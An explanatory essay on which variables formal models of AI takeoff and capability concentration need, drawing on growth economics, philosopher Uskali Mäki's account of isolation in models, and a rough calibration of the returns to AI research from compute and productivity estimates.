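# Which variables formal models of AI takeoff and capability concentration must include

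## What takeoff models calculate and what they leave out

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities rise from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers would help to build their own successors, which might speed up progress, perhaps greatly. Capability concentration is how unequally companies or countries share advanced AI capability, or the income and power it brings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out the danger that a small technical lead at the start of a rapid takeoff could grow into a large lead in power. There is no past takeoff to measure, so economists and forecasters use formal models, all of which leave out most of the world.

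### Four different outputs

Models of takeoff speed can calculate different quantities. One is the growth rate of capability in percent per year, which depends on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests, so that a steady yearly gain in points counts as a constant growth rate. On the raw index, the same gain would be a falling growth rate.

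Some models calculate the time between two levels of capability. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year of engineering work. Davidson guessed that this would take about three years. He guessed about ten years for the time from AI actually being used for 20% of tasks to its being used for more than 95%, provided that the AI did what its makers intended. He expected less than a year between AI that matches human professionals at every cognitive task and AI that far surpasses them. Takeoff in the sense used here begins near the end of his three-year interval, because he expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy. Comparing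 his three years with another estimate of takeoff therefore requires checking where each interval begins.

A fast takeoff can come later than a slow one. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years in his model while holding the difficulty of full automation fixed, full automation arrived three years later than it did with the longer takeoff. This happens because, with the difficulty fixed, a shorter takeoff means that AI begins to help with research only when full automation is already close.

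Growth in economic output is another separate result. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, where work is easily checked, while the abilities most businesses need improve slowly. In a related result from growth theory, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) finds that machines that can replace workers in production would raise economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not.

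A model of concentration must calculate the gap between the leading developer and its followers, so it must include at least two developers. Cunningham and colleagues' equations describe either one firm or a whole economy, so their warning about lopsided power comes from their discussion rather than their mathematics.

### A small formal model

A formal model is a set of equations describing how some quantities determine others. Its variables are the quantities that can change, and its parameters are the numbers that set how strongly one variable affects another.

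The simplest model in which Cunningham and colleagues let AI contribute to AI research has few parts. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is high when developers need little computing power to train a system to a given level. As one rough measure of it, they report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training, *T*, together determine AI capabilities, *C*. Human researchers, *L*, then work with AI of capability *C* to find further improvements, and the existing level of *A* makes those improvements easier or harder to find. In symbols:

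*C* = *f*(*A*, *T*)  and  d*A*/d*t* = *g*(*L*, *C*, *A*)

Here *A* is a stock, an amount that builds up, and d*A*/d*t* is a flow, the amount researchers add in each period. The modeller sets the exogenous variables, *L* and *T*, and the equations determine the endogenous ones, *A* and *C*.

Suppose efficiency is 100 and research adds 10 in a month, a growth rate of 10%. Later, with the same researchers and chips, efficiency reaches 200. If research now adds 20 a month, growth is still 10%. If it adds 15, growth falls to 7.5%, and if it adds 30, growth rises to 15%. Only the last case is what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising with all outside inputs held fixed. AI helps to improve AI in all three cases, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't determine whether growth accelerates.

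The modeller chooses which variables are exogenous and which are endogenous. AI companies use revenue to buy chips, and a model with a fixed *T* leaves this out.

### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is an elasticity of 1. In the example above, where efficiency doubled, the elasticity is about 0.6 if the monthly gain rises from 10 to 15, exactly 1 if it rises to 20, and about 1.6 if it rises to 30.

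Better algorithms act on further discovery by two routes in this model. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps the search. Cunningham and colleagues show that one multiplies the elasticities along a route and then adds up the routes. Say the direct route has an elasticity of 0.3. Say also that one percent more efficiency gives one percent more capability, and that one percent more capability gives 0.5% more discovery. The total is 0.8, and progress slows. Raise that last figure to 0.9 and the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. (These values are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

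The elasticity of substitution is a different number, for how easily one input replaces another. Above 1 economists call the inputs substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use a standard formula for this, which for two equally important inputs reads

*Y* = (½*X*₁^ρ + ½*X*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ).

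Start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1, and then increase the second input alone:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much of one input | Output as that input grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the bottom row, a hundredfold increase almost doubles output, and no further increase can more than double it. Aghion and colleagues describe this effect in terms of "weak links" and connect it with the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Growth is then held back by essential things that are hard to improve. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of desktop computers, which now have 100 million times more transistors than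 people had in the 1970s, but have not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

### Three uses of compute

Computing power, or compute, is the input to AI research that needs the most care, because it has three uses. Training compute is used for the run that produces the final model, experiment compute for trying out research ideas, and inference compute for running finished models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only about $500 million of that to the final training of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments, broadly defined to include synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Inference cost another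 $1.8 billion. These totals are rough because they rest on documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess the accounting period for part of the research spending. They are also old, as OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Denain and Wu also found that final training was a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

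The inference figure mostly reflects the cost of serving customers, whereas a takeoff model requires the amount of compute used to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on that. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, though from an unstated starting point.

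### Good's argument and its single variable

The argument that began the subject lacks most of this apparatus. The statistician Irving John Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

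Good's argument has one variable, the machine's intelligence. Its premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. At least three different outcomes satisfy them. In the first, successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each gain half the one before, so intelligence keeps rising but never reaches 2. In the second, each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to build, so intelligence rises without limit, but ever more slowly. In the third, each machine is 10% better and takes half as long to build. If the first takes a month, infinitely many generations fit into two months, and capability goes to infinity in finite time, which is the strict sense in which Cunningham and colleagues use the word "explosion". Of the three, only this last case leads to Good's conclusion.

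Choosing between them requires at least two things that Good left out. The first is that ideas may get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek note that frontier economies have kept up a roughly constant rate of technological progress for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown enormously. One natural reading is that each further advance takes more effort. Good could still be right, since smarter machines also supply more effort, but his conclusion is no longer certain. It depends on the relative size of two elasticities, which modellers usually combine into a single number for the returns to research.

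Good also left out every input other than intelligence. AI research uses chips, data and, for now, people. If intelligence and experiment compute are strong complements, a research team with vastly cleverer machines and the same chips stays in the bottom row of the table above. A clever enough machine might find ways to learn more from fewer experiments, but that is a claim about the elasticity of substitution, and nothing in the argument supports a value above 1. Including the missing inputs could also strengthen Good's case. If more capable AI earns money that buys more chips, a loop that better algorithms alone could not sustain might still sustain itself.

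### From Good to the models of 2026

Aghion and colleagues put Good's scenario into a mainstream growth model half a century after he described it, and worked out conditions for it. They treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, and found that weak links can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Davidson's 2023 model built on an earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, in which algorithms and hardware improved at a steady exponential rate. He replaced the steady rate with equations in which progress responds to research spending, and he let AI automate part of the research before it could do all of it. His model excluded some kinds of sudden jump in progress and some of the friction in developing and deploying AI, so he adjusted his probabilities by judgement to allow for both. In 2025, researchers turned to whether better software alone could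 sustain an acceleration and whether compute for experiments would run short. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a sequence of models in which researchers, data, all three kinds of compute and the revenue that pays for them can each strengthen or constrain the feedback loop.

Adding variables to a model does not always improve it. Each one brings parameters that somebody has to estimate, often from very little data, and economists deliberately study a few causes while holding out the rest, a practice they call isolation. An omission is dangerous when the missing variable would have reversed the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, calls for outsiders to challenge the core assumptions of takeoff models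 as hard as they would those of climate or macroeconomic models. For anyone who builds or judges a takeoff model, this means working out which of its omissions change the result.

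## Deciding whether a variable can be left out

A critic who points out that a takeoff model omits a factor has to show that the factor matters, because a model that left nothing out would be as hard to understand as the world. Economists argued about omissions long before anyone modelled AI, because their models assume perfectly rational people, costless trade and other things that nobody believes in. Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, has spent much of his career asking how people can learn from such models. He argues that many of the false assumptions serve a purpose, which he calls isolation.

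### Sealing off a cause

Mäki introduced the account in *On the method of isolation in economics* (1992) and has revised it several times since. It starts from a comparison with laboratory experiments. To study one cause, an experimenter physically excludes the others, for example by pumping the air out of a chamber, while a theorist excludes them by assumption. In *MISSing the World* (2009), Mäki gives the example of a model of the sun and a single planet, which sets the pull of every other planet and moon to zero. The assumption is false, but it lets the astronomer study gravity between two bodies without interference.

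A model can leave out a variable by omission or by idealization. Lehtinen, in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, explains that an omission never mentions the variable, while an idealization mentions it and gives it an extreme value such as zero or infinity. Modelers can turn an omission into an idealization by stating what it assumes. This is worth doing with takeoff models because the same omission can stand for different assumptions. A model that omits electricity might assume that electricity makes no difference to AI research, which is plainly false, or that there will always be enough electricity, which could be true for some years and then stop being true.

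Some idealizations that seem to add something fantastic to the world can be read as leaving something out. Economists, for example, often assume that everyone has perfect information. This seems to give people superhuman minds, but Mäki reads it as removing the work of searching for information. Similarly, a takeoff model that assumes every AI researcher uses a new algorithm on the day of its discovery removes the delay between finding an improvement and using it.

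Mäki also distinguishes two directions of isolation. Horizontal isolation drops factors and keeps the same level of detail. Lehtinen repeats Mäki's example of the demand for a good, which depends on its own price and on the prices of everything that people might buy with it or instead of it:

*q*₁ = *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)  becomes  *q*₁ = *f*(*p*₁)

Vertical isolation leaves out detail. For example, an economist who writes output as a function of labour and capital, *Q* = *F*(*L*, *K*), doesn't specify a country, year or kind of machine.

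Takeoff models isolate both horizontally and vertically. Removing experiment compute from the equation for research progress is horizontal isolation. Replacing thousands of chips of different makes, doing different jobs, with a single quantity called "compute" is vertical isolation, which is easier to overlook because the word "compute" is still in the equation. But if chips for experiments are scarce and chips for serving customers are plentiful, the single total hides the shortage as completely as leaving experiments out would.

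### Von Thünen's isolated state

Mäki's favourite example is a model that the German landowner Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826, which some people call the first economic model. Von Thünen imagined one very large town in the middle of a fertile plain, with no other towns, no navigable river or canal, and an uncultivated wilderness cutting it off from the rest of the world. *Models and the locus of their truth* lists sixteen such assumptions, including uniform soil, uniform climate, and farmers who know everything relevant and maximize their revenue. Each assumption removes a possible influence on what farmers grow where, until only distance from the town is left.

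Farmers then compete for land. Land near the town saves transport costs, so its rent is higher, and each farmer weighs rent against transport. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hectare of vegetables just outside the town earns 100 after growing costs, and that each kilometre of carting reduces this by 10. A hectare of grain earns only 40 but loses only 2 per kilometre. Vegetable growers can therefore pay the higher rent up to 7.5 km from the town, and grain growers can from there to 20 km, beyond which neither crop is worth carting. Because carting costs the same in every direction, the result is a set of rings. Von Thünen put milk and vegetables near the town because they spoil, and timber because it is heavy. Grain came further out, and livestock furthest, since animals can walk to market.

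Von Thünen went on to add a navigable river through the town. If transport by water costs a tenth as much as by land, a farm on the bank 30 km upstream pays as much for transport as a farm 3 km away by road. It was too far away to grow anything for the town, but now it grows vegetables. Along the banks, the vegetable zone reaches 75 km and the grain zone 200 km. At right angles to the river from the town, the boundaries stay where they were, so the rings become long, thin shapes that taper along the river.

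So leaving out the river gave a badly wrong answer about the farm upstream. But transport costs still determine what farmers grow in the same way, and the river has an effect only because it changes those costs. Mäki concludes that a model can be true about the cause it isolates even though its assumptions are false and no map shows its rings. *Isolation, idealization and truth in economics* (Mäki, 1994) describes this as the difference between the whole truth, a complete description, and truth about the essentials. Von Thünen had said much the same. He made his assumptions to establish the working of a factor that "we see but dimly in reality", where it is always in conflict with others.

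Readers cannot tell from a model alone which of its parts are supposed to be true. The modeller has to supply what Mäki calls a commentary, explaining what the model is for and where it should resemble the world. Takeoff models badly need one, because the feedback from better AI to faster research may correspond to something real while the date at which the model reaches some level of capability is as artificial as von Thünen's rings. Readers who want to plan around that date need to be told if it is artificial.

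### Putting factors back

De-isolation brings a missing factor back into a model or corrects a distorting idealization. Re-isolation replaces one explanatory factor with another. Davidson de-isolated Bio Anchors when he let algorithmic progress respond to research spending. A modeller who thought that researchers had plenty of ideas but could run few experiments might re-isolate by explaining progress with experiment compute instead of the number of researchers.

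Mäki rejects the common view that a model gets closer to the truth only as it gets more complicated. He argues that von Thünen's simplest model already contains the truth about transport costs. He accepts that other truths, such as what grows upstream, require de-isolation, which means adding back factors the model left out.

According to Lehtinen, disputes about a theory typically start when somebody attacks one of its isolations. Economists tend to know which of their assumptions are the most problematic, and their colleagues remind them if they don't. Often they would build the more realistic model if they knew how. The philosopher Jack Vromen has studied one such dispute, over standard price theory, in which paying people more for something gets more of it. Critics pointed to cases of "crowding out", in which a payment makes people less willing to do what they used to do for its own sake.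 Vromen finds that Mäki's scheme of adding and replacing factors fits this dispute well but is incomplete, because the newer models both add people's own motivation to the list of causes and specify how it interacts with payment.

The same is true of takeoff, where much of the argument is about omitted inputs. Identifying a missing input settles very little until someone also specifies how it combines with the others. For example, if a modeller adds experiment compute to a model that had only research labour, a large increase in compute could raise output enormously or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

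### What an assumption is for

The philosopher Alan Musgrave, in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), distinguished three things an economist might mean by the same false-looking statement. Lehtinen illustrates the first, a negligibility assumption, with an economist who wants to know who ends up paying when a government raises the sales tax on groceries by three percentage points. The economist may assume that the government has a balanced budget. It probably doesn't, but the economist means that the imbalance makes no noticeable difference to who pays the tax, and that can be true. A model of a one-year takeoff makes a negligibility assumption when it ignores how many students are starting computer science degrees, since almost none of them will do any research before the year is over.

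A domain assumption defines where a model applies. Many takeoff models contain no government that halts AI research. If this is a domain assumption, the model describes only worlds in which research continues and does not estimate how likely those worlds are. Readers can easily mistake it for the negligibility assumption that governments will make no difference.

A heuristic assumption is a temporary one that makes the first version of a model manageable. A modeller might begin with a single AI developer, work out how fast it improves, and add rivals afterwards. Mäki prefers to call these "early-step" assumptions, to stress that they are meant to be removed. Frank Hindriks, another philosopher, stresses that they make the mathematics tractable. Musgrave thought that all three kinds of assumption ought to be true. Mäki exempts the early-step kind, which seems right, but the exemption should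 end if the modeller never removes the assumption. A model that only ever includes one developer cannot support a conclusion about the gap between developers.

Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) supplies the other half of the test. Solow accepted that all theory depends on assumptions that are not quite true, but argued that "crucial" assumptions, those to which the conclusions are sensitive, must be reasonably realistic. He was criticising the growth theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which a growing economy balanced on a knife edge and any slip led to rising unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow traced the knife edge to the assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). It disappeared when he let firms substitute one for the other.

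The elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is just as crucial in models of takeoff. Solow's own model treats technological progress as exogenous. That assumption didn't weaken his argument about the knife edge, but it would be crucial in a model of whether AI speeds up AI research, because it would rule out the effect being studied.

### A four-part test

The following test for whether a variable can be left out combines these writers' ideas with the growth theory of the previous section. None of the writers offers a checklist for this decision. The test assumes that the modeller has already fixed the question and the horizon, the length of time that the answer covers.

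1. Does the factor change within the horizon?
2. Does it respond to the variables already in the model?
3. Is it a complement to them?
4. Would a plausible value reverse the conclusion?

The answers to the first two questions determine how the factor should enter the model, if it enters at all. A factor that doesn't change can be a constant. A factor that changes independently of what happens in the model needs a path over time, which the modeller can set from outside. A factor that responds to what happens in the model should be endogenous, since otherwise the model lacks a feedback loop.

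The third question is included because a factor can matter a great deal even if it stays constant. The number of chips hardly changes in a month, but if chips are a strong complement to research labour, that number limits what any amount of intelligence can achieve, so even a one-month model needs to include it. A constant factor that is easy to replace is much safer to leave out.

The fourth question, Solow's, is whether the factor affects the conclusion. This question is decisive because many factors change, respond and complement other inputs without affecting the conclusion. To answer it, a modeler finds the value at which the conclusion would flip, then asks whether the real value could plausibly lie on the other side. Sometimes the flipping value is so extreme that rough knowledge of the real one is enough. If nobody knows the plausible range, the factor should stay in the model, with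 its uncertainty shown.

### A fixed stock of chips, over one year and over ten

Many models of AI research hold the stock of chips fixed. Over one year, the stock changes as factories deliver more chips, but it hardly responds to what AI achieves that year because new factories take years to build. Over ten years, it also responds to what AI achieves, because companies with capable AI can earn money, order chips and pay for factories.

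The amount of compute used for research can change even when the total stock is fixed. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2024 and moved all of its inference compute to research, it would have had 36% more compute for research without any new chips, according to Epoch AI's spending estimates. A developer could make part of this shift within days. Each company's share of a fixed world stock can also change, which matters for models of concentration.

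Chips very probably complement research labour to some degree at either horizon, because researchers need them to test ideas. The model should therefore include chips even if their number never changes.

To see whether they could reverse the conclusion, take the case from the previous section in which one percent more algorithmic efficiency gives 0.8% more discovery. With outside inputs fixed, growth slows down. Suppose also that one percent more chips gives 0.5% more discovery, and that efficiency starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year. With *A* for efficiency and *K* for chips, both starting at 1, and time in years:

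d*A*/d*t* = *A*^0.8 × *K*^0.5

The table compares a fixed stock of chips with one that doubles every year. (The parameters are again invented. The growth rates are those at the moment in question.)

| | Chips fixed | Chips double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after 1 year | 2.5 times the start | 2.9 times the start |
| Growth rate after 1 year | 83% a year | 114% a year |
| Efficiency after 10 years | 243 times the start | 2.4 million times the start |
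| Growth rate after 10 years | 33% a year | 169% a year |

Holding chips constant adds little error to a one-year forecast of how much algorithms will improve, since 2.5 is close to 2.9 and other uncertainties are probably larger. Over ten years, the same assumption makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about ten thousand.

However, a short horizon doesn't by itself make an omission safe. If the question is whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, the assumption already fails in the first year. In this example, the answer flips once the stock of chips grows by more than about 49% a year. The modeller then has to find out whether chips could plausibly grow that fast, which is much easier to investigate than takeoff as a whole.

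The chips in the right-hand column are set outside the model, and growth there would eventually level off at about 173% a year. The effect could be stronger if chips responded to capability. Suppose 1% more efficiency leads, after some delay, to 0.5% more chips. Efficiency then also affects discovery through chips, with an elasticity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding this to the original 0.8 gives 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, so the slowdown becomes a self-sustaining acceleration. A ten-year model with fixed chips omits this second effect, so with the original 0.8 it can only show a slowdown.

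Holding the stock of chips fixed is right at any time horizon for one question, whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. The fixed stock is therefore part of the question, much as von Thünen asked what distance alone would do. A correct answer can still be a poor forecast of the next ten years, because the stock of chips will not stay fixed.

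### Does isolation describe what modellers do?

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden suggested that modellers construct imaginary worlds they hope are credible, rather than isolate features of the real world. One of his main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represent two groups of households. A coin moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even weak preferences can produce strongly separated neighbourhoods that no household wanted. Sugden compares the step from the checkerboard to real cities with ordinary induction. If the same causes have produced segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we can expect to find them at work in Cleveland, and he treats the checkerboard as another city from which we can generalise in this way.

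Mäki replies that isolation describes the finished model, not how its maker arrived at it. Schelling's checkerboard has no zoning laws, income differences or collective action, so it isolates the effect of individual preferences, however he came up with it. This seems a fair answer, and it means the four-part test can be applied to a model invented from nothing.

Sugden's induction is harder to apply to takeoff because nobody has observed one. Schelling's model can be compared with real segregated cities, such as Baltimore and Detroit, whose segregation it might explain. A takeoff model has no such cases. Mäki makes a weaker claim for Schelling's model than Sugden does. In his view, it shows how segregation could come about, and empirical research has to establish whether any actual city became segregated that way. Most takeoff models support a similarly limited claim. They describe ways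 in which AI research could accelerate, and evidence on their parameters is needed to judge whether it would.

In Mäki's account, a model's false assumptions concern only the surroundings of the isolated cause. Grüne-Yanoff (2011) argues in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* that models usually idealize the cause as well. Standard economic theory, for instance, assumes that people can rank any two options, though real people often can't. Economists can't set incomplete rankings aside and add them back later, as physicists can with air resistance, because the standard utility function is defined only when rankings are complete, and most of the theory depends on that function.

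Takeoff models have a close counterpart in the variable *C*, for AI capabilities. Using *C* implies that any two AI systems can be ranked, but if one is better at mathematics and the other at planning experiments, there may be no fact about which is more capable. Without *C*, however, a modeller can no longer ask how much discovery rises when capability rises by one percent. The four-part test does not help decide whether to keep *C*, because it concerns factors outside the model and *C* is central to the model.

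Grüne-Yanoff suggests treating isolation as a mark of success for models that are intended to isolate. Such a model falls short if the modeller has made deliberately false assumptions about the thing under study, as is the case for most takeoff models. The modeller can at least divide *C* into two or more abilities and check whether the conclusion still holds, though this produces a new model rather than a corrected version of the old one.

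### Results that come from the mathematics

Nancy Cartwright, in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (2007), worries about assumptions that do not help isolate a cause. Galileo could study falling bodies by reducing friction and other disturbances. Economists have few general principles to reason from, so they add structure to their models until a result follows. The result may then depend on that structure and tell us little about what the cause would do elsewhere. Mäki concedes part of this in *Realism from the 'lands of Kaleva'*, a 2008 interview with Mireles-Flores. He says that many idealizing assumptions are made for mathematical reasons, and that philosophers still need criteria for telling which ones distort important facts.

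Infinite capability in finite time is a good candidate for a result of this kind. Suppose growth again starts at 100% a year, with chips fixed, but one percent more efficiency now gives 1.2% more discovery, at every level of efficiency. Efficiency passes 100 times its starting level after about three years and becomes infinite after five. The projection for the last two years depends on the elasticity staying at 1.2 in conditions that nobody has observed. Modellers keep it constant largely because this makes the equations easy to solve. If it fell to 0.9 once efficiency had risen a hundredfold, efficiency would never become infinite, although the first three years would look the same.

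The natural way to defend the result is to derive it again with other functional forms, which is called robustness analysis. A claim about the first hundredfold gain might well survive this test. The prediction of an infinity is much less likely to, and a modeller who wants to keep it should give some reason to think that the elasticity does not fall.

Even a modeller who knows which factor is missing may find it hard to put back. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan, in *Deidealization: No Easy Reversals* (2019), argue against the idea that one can undo an idealization just by reversing the steps that produced it. The parts of a model depend on one another, so changing one often means reformulating the rest, and de-idealizing becomes creative work in its own right. The four-part test is still useful, but this makes it harder to act on, because a modeller who decides that chips belong in the model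 may have to rebuild the model around them.

Leaving out a variable can also distort the estimates of the parameters that remain. Suppose researchers' cumulative effort doubled over some period and algorithmic efficiency doubled twice. A model with researchers as its only input would give returns to research of 2. But if developers were also buying chips, and the extra experiments account for one of the two doublings, the researchers' own contribution was only 1. Adding chips to the model while keeping the value of 2 would count the chips twice, so the returns to research have to be estimated again with chips included.

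## Setting the returns to AI research

The returns to research are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a model where AI does the research, they largely determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Most modellers define them with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The Jones equation and its two exponents

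With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, the equation is

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *R*^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant that fixes the units.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time often try the same ideas or wait for each other's results, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

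The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it further. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which a constant number of researchers can keep growth going forever, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these exponents.

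The returns to research are λ divided by β. If effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the growth rate of efficiency settles at that rate multiplied by the returns. With returns of 0.5, for example, efficiency doubles every two years if effort doubles every year. If effort stops growing and β is above 0, efficiency still rises, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

### Why full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration

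*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

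When AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the work gets harder. Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

The Jones equation gives the same result once effort depends on efficiency. Suppose that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises only if λ is larger than β, that is, if returns are above 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive such a ratio from an equation of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

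With returns of 1.2 and β set to 1, each doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table adds cases in which both exponents are half as large. (Times are multiples of the first doubling.)

| Returns | λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
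|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 | any | same as λ | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 13.9 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.15 | 20.2 | No limit |

So the ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, and their size determines how strongly. The top row's λ of 1.2 is odd because it means that doubling the effort more than doubles progress, whereas duplicated effort would make progress less than double. A modeller could defend it by arguing that better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, so that effort more than doubles when efficiency doubles. Without that argument, the second row is the more natural way to get returns of 1.2, and it takes about twice as long to reach infinity.

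Returns below 1 don't rule out fast progress either. Eth and Davidson consider a case where returns are 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If we ignore duplicated effort, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with a year of current progress from software and hardware combined. To predict how fast progress will be, a modeller therefore needs the length of the first doubling as well as the returns.

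### The condition for today's AI

AI does not yet do all the research, so effort rises less than in proportion to efficiency. The baseline condition of Cunningham and colleagues covers this case. The direct effect of past ideas (1 − β in the Jones equation) and the effect through AI capability must together exceed 1. If research effort is the only other thing that affects discovery, the condition becomes

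returns to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

Each "gain" is an elasticity. The doubling times in the table assume that the last two terms multiply to 1. If AI contributes nothing to research, the middle term is 0 and no value of the returns can produce an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the returns at 1 by dividing the growth rate of compute efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, which means efficiency has roughly tripled. Developers' staff and their chips for experiments have also each roughly tripled every year.

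They use 6.5 for the last term. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They derive the figure from how much index scores rise with training compute. It is valid for algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way, which is doubtful if some algorithms help only very large models.

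The middle term must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown a clear speedup for engineers using AI, so Cunningham and colleagues assume a starting gain of zero. In a later survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16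 ≈ 4.

With these numbers, the left side of the condition is about 0.56, well below 1. (The 15% is a continuous rate. Compounded like the 9%, it would be 17%, so the gap is slightly wider than it looks.) To reach 1, research effort would have had to grow about twelvefold over the 16 points instead of fourfold.

### How far to trust the 15% and the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and distrust both numbers. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Staff were judging their own productivity, and people are only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for them means a smaller gain for research as a whole. These points suggest that the 9% is too high. The survey also accompanied a different model from the one at the end of the 16 points, and that mismatch could make the 9% either too high or too low.

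But the 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points raised productivity by 14% and the last eight multiplied it by 3.5. The average would still be 9% per point, but the increase over the last eight would be 17% per point, enough to reach the threshold. The calibration is therefore much better evidence about the whole period since February 2025 than about the latest models.

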